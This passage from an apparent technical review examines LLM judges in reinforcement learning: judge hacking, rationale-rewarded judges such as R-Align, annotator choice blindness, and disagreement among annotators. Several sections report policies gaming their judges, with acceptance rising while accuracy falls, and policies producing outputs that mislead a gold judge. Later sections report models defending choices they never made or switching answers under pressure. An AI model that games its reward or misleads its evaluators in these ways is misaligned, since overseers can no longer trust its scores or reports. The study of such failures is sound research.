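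Checking the rationales would give a warning if the second judge openly praised formatting, but not if it had learned to cite the wrong day instead.

A policy can also exploit a judge that writes no rationale. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The judge saw a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the answer was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

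Across 12 combinations of policy and judge in this experiment, the judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is wide, but the result is a reason not to dismiss verdict accuracy.

### A collapse that the benchmarks didn't predict

Lai and colleagues compared two real judges with similar accuracy. RRM-32B, which learned from a verdict-only reward, and Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model with no special training as a judge, gave these results in per cent:

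| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | 40.0 |

Each judge then trained a Qwen3-8B policy on requests from Chatbot Arena, with the same settings. Reward rose steadily for both policies. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general requests, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

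Growth in answer length probably doesn't explain the collapse, because the training program gave −1 to any answer that was longer than the reference by more than a set margin, between 40% and 60%, whatever the verdict. The policy could still have exploited many other surface cues.

Lai and colleagues conclude that high spurious correctness directly causes such a decline. The comparison can't establish this, because the judges also differ in size, starting model and training. Training with RRM as the judge doesn't always harm a policy, either. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that reinforcement learning with an RRM judge, on data without answer keys, significantly improved a model's score on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. The two results are compatible if RRM judges well where it can work out the answer but relies on surface cues in ordinary conversation.

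### What seven judges can show

Lai and colleagues also calculated how well a judge's benchmark scores predict the average score of the policy it trains. They compared verdict accuracy with a joint score, the share of all pairs on which the judge gives both the right verdict and an acceptable rationale. The table shows their correlations, followed by those recalculated from their published scores without RRM-32B.

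| Judge's score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Joint score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Joint score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The correlations are based on RRM-32B and the untrained, verdict-only and R-Align versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With only seven judges, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, and the interval for the correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.7 to 0.99. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the judges are unrelated, and six of the seven come from two starting models.

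The joint score therefore seems to correlate with better policies, but the figures are weak evidence that verdict accuracy is a poor predictor. Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, which gave accurate verdicts but trained a bad policy. Without it, the joint score still has the higher correlation on every test, but the margin is unreliable with only six judges.

Verdict-only training clearly worsened the 14B judge's rationales, but this did no visible harm to the policy that the judge trained. The decline in rationales lowered the judge's joint score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy still averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained with the untouched Qwen3-14B.

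### Policies trained by judges that were rewarded for their reasons

The R-Align judges, which earned a reward only if both the verdict and the rationale passed, trained better policies on average than the verdict-only judges did. All the policies started from Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Start | 8B judge, verdict-only | 8B judge, R-Align | 14B judge, verdict-only | 14B judge, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
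| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (difficult requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
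| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

With the 8B judge, R-Align scored more than three points lower on both IFBench and MultiChallenge. With the 14B judge, it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench and no better on IFBench. Lai and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so some of the differences in either direction may be noise.

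The 8B comparison is more informative than the 14B one because the two 8B judges' verdict accuracies were within 0.6 points on all three benchmarks. The policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge still averaged 2.1 points higher, which suggests that rewarding reasons improved verdicts on the policy's own answers in ways the benchmarks did not capture. The 14B R-Align judge was also almost four points more accurate on RewardBench 2, which could account for some of its policy's advantage.

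On the first five tests, which have answers that a program can check, the R-Align policies averaged 55.4 and 57.0, compared with 53.7 and 55.8 for the verdict-only policies and 57.8 before training. So R-Align mostly reduced the damage that training did to the policy's existing skills. The improvements over the starting model came on the last three tests, which language models grade.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the 30B judge trained on the multiplied reward, which scores a right verdict by how well its reasons match the annotators'. They first gave a Qwen base model a little supervised training, then trained it for 90 steps with either this judge or its verdict-only counterpart. The policies' scores on Arena-Hard v2, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

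| Judge | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 12.6% (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.1% (38.8 to 43.3) |
| Verdict-only | 19.1% (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0% (60.3 to 63.6) |
| Multiplied reward | 21.2% (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1% (67.5 to 71.0) |

The gain in creative writing is clear, while the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a judge trained on verdicts alone fails to check, so the policy can ignore them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

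The judge trained on the multiplied reward also gave more accurate verdicts. Better verdicts should train a better policy even if the rationales are no better. The experiment shows that rewarding reasons produced a more useful judge, but it does not show that a policy benefits from better rationales when verdict accuracy stays the same.

### Reasoning judges are not automatically robust

The study in which Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge also found that agreement on test examples was a poor guide to the resulting policies. They trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using the smaller judges for the reward and the gold judge for evaluation. Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the gold judge were very different:

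| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's final score from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.34 | High |
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO alone | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.94 | High |

The last two judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but the gold judge rated highly only the policies trained by the one that had imitated its thinking traces. Making the non-reasoning judges larger delayed the decline in the gold judge's scores but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting far from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

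The policies trained with reasoning judges scored well partly by producing outputs that misled the gold judge and other judges. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for teaching a judge how to reason, since written reasoning doesn't by itself make a judge robust. The student judges had learned from the gold judge's traces and probably shared some of its weaknesses, in which case the gold judge was not an independent check on them.

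The same problem affects the evidence from Arena-Hard, where a language model also decides the scores. One of Liu and colleagues' policies, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Nothing suggests that the policies in the other two studies misled the benchmark's judge. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for only 90 steps, whereas the steep rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after 700 to 1,000 steps. But a higher score on such a benchmark can't rule out that a policy misled the judge. R-Align's results in mathematics are more reliable evidence because those answers can be checked.

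### Good policies from reasons written afterwards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that even a judge whose rationale can't have influenced its verdict may train a good policy. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against fixed criteria, one at a time. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The researchers used two judges to train policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger model graded the policies on two tests in each field.

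Judges that wrote the critique after the verdict trained the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, counting ties. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, they did so in all eight of its settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, inaccuracies in the critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. In that case, making the verdict depend on the rationale would harm the policy, because the rationale is worse than the judge's immediate impression.

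The differences were often small, though, and the comparison with judges that wrote no critique casts doubt on them. Qwen2.5-3B has no hidden thinking trace, so a critique written after the verdict can't affect that verdict. Yet policies trained with it as the judge scored higher in seven of eight settings when it added a critique than when it gave only a verdict, and they tied in the eighth. The advantage must come from the wording of the prompt, where the judge reads that it will have to explain itself, or from chance.

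Zhang and colleagues also found that less accurate verdicts can train better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings examined, but the policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Finer ratings produce fewer ties between answers, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. A judge's usefulness in training therefore depends partly on how finely it distinguishes the policy's answers, and neither its verdict accuracy nor a check of its rationales measures that.

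## Can a preference verdict have a correct rationale at all?

Rewarding a judge for matching a reference rationale assumes that every preference label has correct reasons and that someone has written them down. Both assumptions are doubtful. People often disagree about which answer is better and why, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people can be sincerely wrong about the reasons for their own choices.

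### Three meanings of "correct"

A correct rationale could be the actual cause of the annotator's choice, a good argument for that choice, or a statement of the criterion that the developer wants the judge to apply. Suppose an annotator chose the short summary of the water notice, answer A, out of a dislike of bullet points. The developer, meanwhile, is training a judge to check explicit instructions and leaves factual errors to another program. Three rationales for the same verdict then fare quite differently:

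| Judge's rationale for A | Cause of the choice | Good argument | Developer's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's bullet points are tiresome | Yes | No | No |
| B gives the wrong day | No | Yes | No |
| B exceeds the word limit | No | Yes | Yes |

Each meaning also requires a different check. An experimenter could find the cause by showing the annotator answer B without its bullet points and seeing whether the choice changes. Anyone can check the argument by comparing B with the notice, but checking the criterion requires the developer's guidelines.

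Existing reference rationales mix the three. When Lai and colleagues had Gemini merge several annotators' comments into one reference for R-Align, they instructed it to favour annotators who pointed out objective errors over those who cited tone or style, and to side with whoever enforced the user's constraints strictly. These rules are sensible, but they are the developer's criteria. If two annotators chose an answer for its style and a third for its accuracy, Gemini would probably cite accuracy in the reference. For pairs with only a label, Gemini wrote an argument for a choice that somebody else had made. Annotators' own comments come closest to the cause of the verdict, if annotators know why they chose as they did.

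### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, they mostly rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a choice. In one experiment they cite, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the essay's position, but reported that they had already held their new opinion a week earlier. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a better-known experiment, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

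Nisbett and Wilson expect such explanations to be right when the real influence is easy to notice and is also a plausible cause. An annotator who rejected answer B because it gave the wrong day would probably report this correctly, but one swayed by length or by the order of the answers might not. If so, human references are least reliable about the surface cues that developers most want judges to avoid.

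The claim was controversial from the start. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete, and argued that their data didn't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints to participants about how they should behave. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar claim about morality. According to Wu's summary, Haidt held that moral judgments come from quick automatic evaluations, and that conscious reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards.

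Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in at most 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had actually chosen. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness, and later studies also reported it for consumer preferences and moral decisions.

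Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that the participants were blind. They ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant objected, and people later admitted noticing swaps they hadn't mentioned. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled out a fear of speaking up. The new evidence is stronger than interviews, although some comparisons rest on few people. Only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable data for swaps they didn't report.

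Covert detection would show that people remember what they chose, but not that they know why they chose it, which was Nisbett and Wilson's question. Written reasons would also be no easier to interpret, since a participant who notices the swap and politely explains the swapped choice anyway is knowingly making up a reason.

### Annotators who explained choices they hadn't made

Wu moved the experiment to the task that produces preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. In four comparisons, the page where participants justified their choice showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The answer they had chosen was no longer visible. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

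In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, which shines like a star in the morning. The page then displayed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

This example isn't typical, however. Wu also sorted the justifications by the answer they seemed to describe:

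| Content of the justification | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Says that this is not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected answer, and considerably more described the one the participant had actually chosen. The 91% figure also depends on a strict definition of detection. Participants who criticised the displayed answer without saying it was the wrong one counted as not having noticed the swap. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the classification, though Wu reports checking their first round by hand.

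The swaps changed what people explained but left their recorded choices intact, so they don't show that preference labels are wrong. Wu's other evidence about labels comes from a separate experiment that trained ordinary scalar reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by less than a point with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. This shows that accuracy is a poor way to detect bad labels, but failing to notice a swap doesn't reverse a label, and real annotation platforms don't make such swaps.

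The human experiment is more directly worrying for reference rationales. Justifications of unnoticed swaps didn't differ from genuine ones in length or writing time, so a developer couldn't use either to pick them out. Over a third were also too vague to serve as references. Ordinary annotation is less worrying for two reasons. Professional platforms often keep both answers in view, and Wang and colleagues argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that having to give reasons makes annotators compare more carefully. If an annotator looks for a fault to write down, finds one and then decides, the stated reason did influence the choice.

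### Models told that they had chosen otherwise

Wu then tried a similar trick on 15 language models. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

The models had an advantage over people because their first reply was still in their context. When Wu cut that reply to the choice alone, acceptance of false accounts of that choice rose significantly in four of the 15 models. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false account, and one accepted them less often than before. In the abstract, Wu mentions the rise to over 50% but not that most models showed no significant rise. The result suggests that some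 models identify their own choice by comparing the new claim with their earlier reasons, and will defend the opposite choice once those reasons are removed.

Open pressure got models to switch to the other answer far more often than a false account of their choice did. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. These models deferred without losing track of their original choice, and then argued for the new one.

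Models are therefore not an obvious replacement for annotators as a source of the true causes of verdicts. A model that explains a verdict after the fact may produce an argument for whichever verdict the prompt attributes to it. The argument may still be good, but we can only tell by checking it against the two answers.

### Disagreement about answers and reasons

Even if all annotators knew their own reasons perfectly, those reasons might differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of answers. It left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators still favoured different answers on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3.

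The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement. The most common ones, in per cent of the disagreements, were as follows (one pair can have several causes):

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Request open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

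Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement).

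In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer covers the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. "The first is thorough" and "the second gets to the point" are both true, but they support opposite verdicts. Grading against a single reference rationale would mark one of them as wrong.

Ordinary reward models hide such disagreement among annotators. One leading scalar model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most of them had called a tie. Prompted judges also tend to pick a clear winner where people are divided, which penalises a policy for asking the user to clarify an unclear request.

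Tests of rationales mostly exclude pairs on which annotators disagree. HelpSteer3, for instance, leaves out pairs with wide disagreement. For their creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues collected three annotators' opinions on each of 350 pairs and discarded those with disagreement, which left 207. If disagreement here means a split over the better answer, two annotators picked at random agreed on about 73% of the original pairs. That is well above the 50% expected from coin flips, but the test can't show what a correct rationale would look like for the 143 discarded pairs.

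The filtering also removes individual comments from the pairs that remain. In the earlier example about Margaret Thatcher and "Geoffrey Hurd", one annotator noted that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, and GPT-5 dropped the comment as extraneous. But Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, so the user may well have meant him, and both answers discuss Geoffrey Howe instead. That omission doesn't favour either answer, but a judge that noticed it would have got no credit for a perceptive remark.

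### Do strong models converge on the right reasons?

Lai and colleagues think it matters little in practice that a verdict can have several valid rationales, because strong models rarely fail the comparison with the reference. They infer that the reasons in good preference data are objective enough for one reference to suffice.

The agreement has other possible explanations. Large models learn from much of the same text, so they may tend to give similar reasons. Gemini 3 Pro was also both author and grader, which could favour models that give reasons like its own.

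Lai and colleagues' results give this suspicion some support. On HelpSteer3, where the references come from human comments, the rationales of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to match the references for about 12% of correct verdicts. On PPE-Preference, where Gemini had only labels to work from, the figure was 7% to 9%. The models' rationales thus matched Gemini's guesses more often than they matched reasons drawn from people. This isn't conclusive, because the models got fewer verdicts right on PPE-Preference, and the reasons for those verdicts may have been more obvious.

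A fairer test would have models from several companies independently write reasons for the same verdicts, have people grade whether the reasons match, and then repeat this with the labels reversed. If the models agreed just as often on reasons for preferring the worse answer, their agreement would be weak evidence that the reasons were right.

Wang and colleagues found that the best models recover only about 40% of human reasons. They and Lai and colleagues measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. R-Align's check requires only the decisive reason, while rationale consistency counts every reason that any of several annotators gave. Both results would follow if most filtered pairs had one fault that nearly everyone noticed and several smaller ones that different people noticed.

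The 40% figure also lacks a human baseline. If three annotators each contributed a different third of the list, each would recover only 33% of it. In the Thatcher example, judging by the comments Wang and colleagues print, one annotator gave two of the three listed reasons and the other two annotators gave at most one each, an average of 44% at best. A human baseline for the whole dataset would be easy to compute by scoring each annotator against a list built from the others' reasons. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the best models are far below human agreement or close to it.

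Hong and colleagues took nearly the opposite view from Lai and colleagues. Their self-distillation method leaves the judge several suitable criteria instead of teaching it one wording. To test it, they had the judge pick the best of eight answers to each creative-writing request in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with a set of standard answers and judged the winners better 63.2% of the time, against 55.6% for winners picked by a verdict-only judge. However, self-distillation on all tokens reached 61.2%, so most of the gain came from using the annotators' reasons, and the extra two points for keeping several criteria could be noise.

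### What can be checked in a subjective verdict

A verdict can depend on taste even when most sentences in its rationale don't. A program can count the words in answer B or check whether it contains a phrase the judge quotes. A reader can check "Thursday" against the notice. But neither can establish how to weigh a wrong day against a layout that is easier to scan.

The reference lists don't separate checkable claims from matters of opinion. In the example of the advertisements for Tips, three of the four human reasons are checkable, provided the limit of 100 is taken to mean characters. The fourth, that hashtags are inappropriate in advertisements, is an opinion, and a debatable one for advertisements on social media. OpenAI's o3 gave the three checkable reasons and lost a quarter of its score for not objecting to the hashtags.

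One can make the uncheckable part explicit by working out how much weight the verdict needs. In the earlier scoring of the two summaries, A led by 6 points on accuracy and B led by 5 on being easy to scan. If these were the only criteria and accuracy had weight $w$, A would win when

$$6w > 5(1-w), \qquad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

A judge could then report that A is better for anyone who gives accuracy more than about 45% of the weight. This conditional claim can be right or wrong in a way that "A is better" can't, though the scores behind it still involve some judgment. So a preference verdict can have a correct rationale, in the sense of a good argument, but often only relative to weights that somebody has to choose.

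### Alternatives to a single reference

The most obvious change is to keep each annotator's reasons as a separate reference and accept a rationale that matches any of them. This would stop penalising judges for siding with one sensible annotator over another, but it would also make chance matches more common. If an unsound rationale independently has a 10% chance of matching each reference, it will match at least one of three about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A developer would therefore want to check a rationale's factual claims separately, and to accept true reasons that no annotator mentioned.

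Stating the weights in advance suits a developer who cares mainly about the third meaning of correctness. The judge no longer has to infer what annotators valued, and a rationale is wrong if it departs from the stated weights. But the weights then express the developer's values instead of the annotators', so some labels will conflict with them. Keeping those labels in the training data would reward the judge for verdicts that contradict the weights.

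The judge could also abstain when the checkable facts don't settle the matter, or report how divided people are likely to be. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with scalar reward models by predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Their models were better at telling pairs that divide people from pairs they agree on, with a gain of 0.16 in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

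For a generative judge, let $p$ be the stated probability that an annotator prefers A, and let $v$ be 1 if the annotator did and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

$$R = 1-(p-v)^2$$

Suppose three of four annotators prefer A. A judge that gives A a 75% chance of being preferred scores 0.81 on average, while one that gives it 100% scores 0.75, so the reward favours reporting the split accurately. Simply letting the judge abstain doesn't create this incentive. If it can avoid being wrong by calling a tie, it may call one even for the water notice, where one answer is clearly better.

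Rewarding a judge for its probabilities still leaves its reasons unchecked. Rewarding reasons on every pair except the divisive ones could backfire, as a similar mixture of rewards did for RM-NLHF. For a divisive pair, it may make more sense to ask the judge for the best case for each response and reward it for getting the facts right in both.
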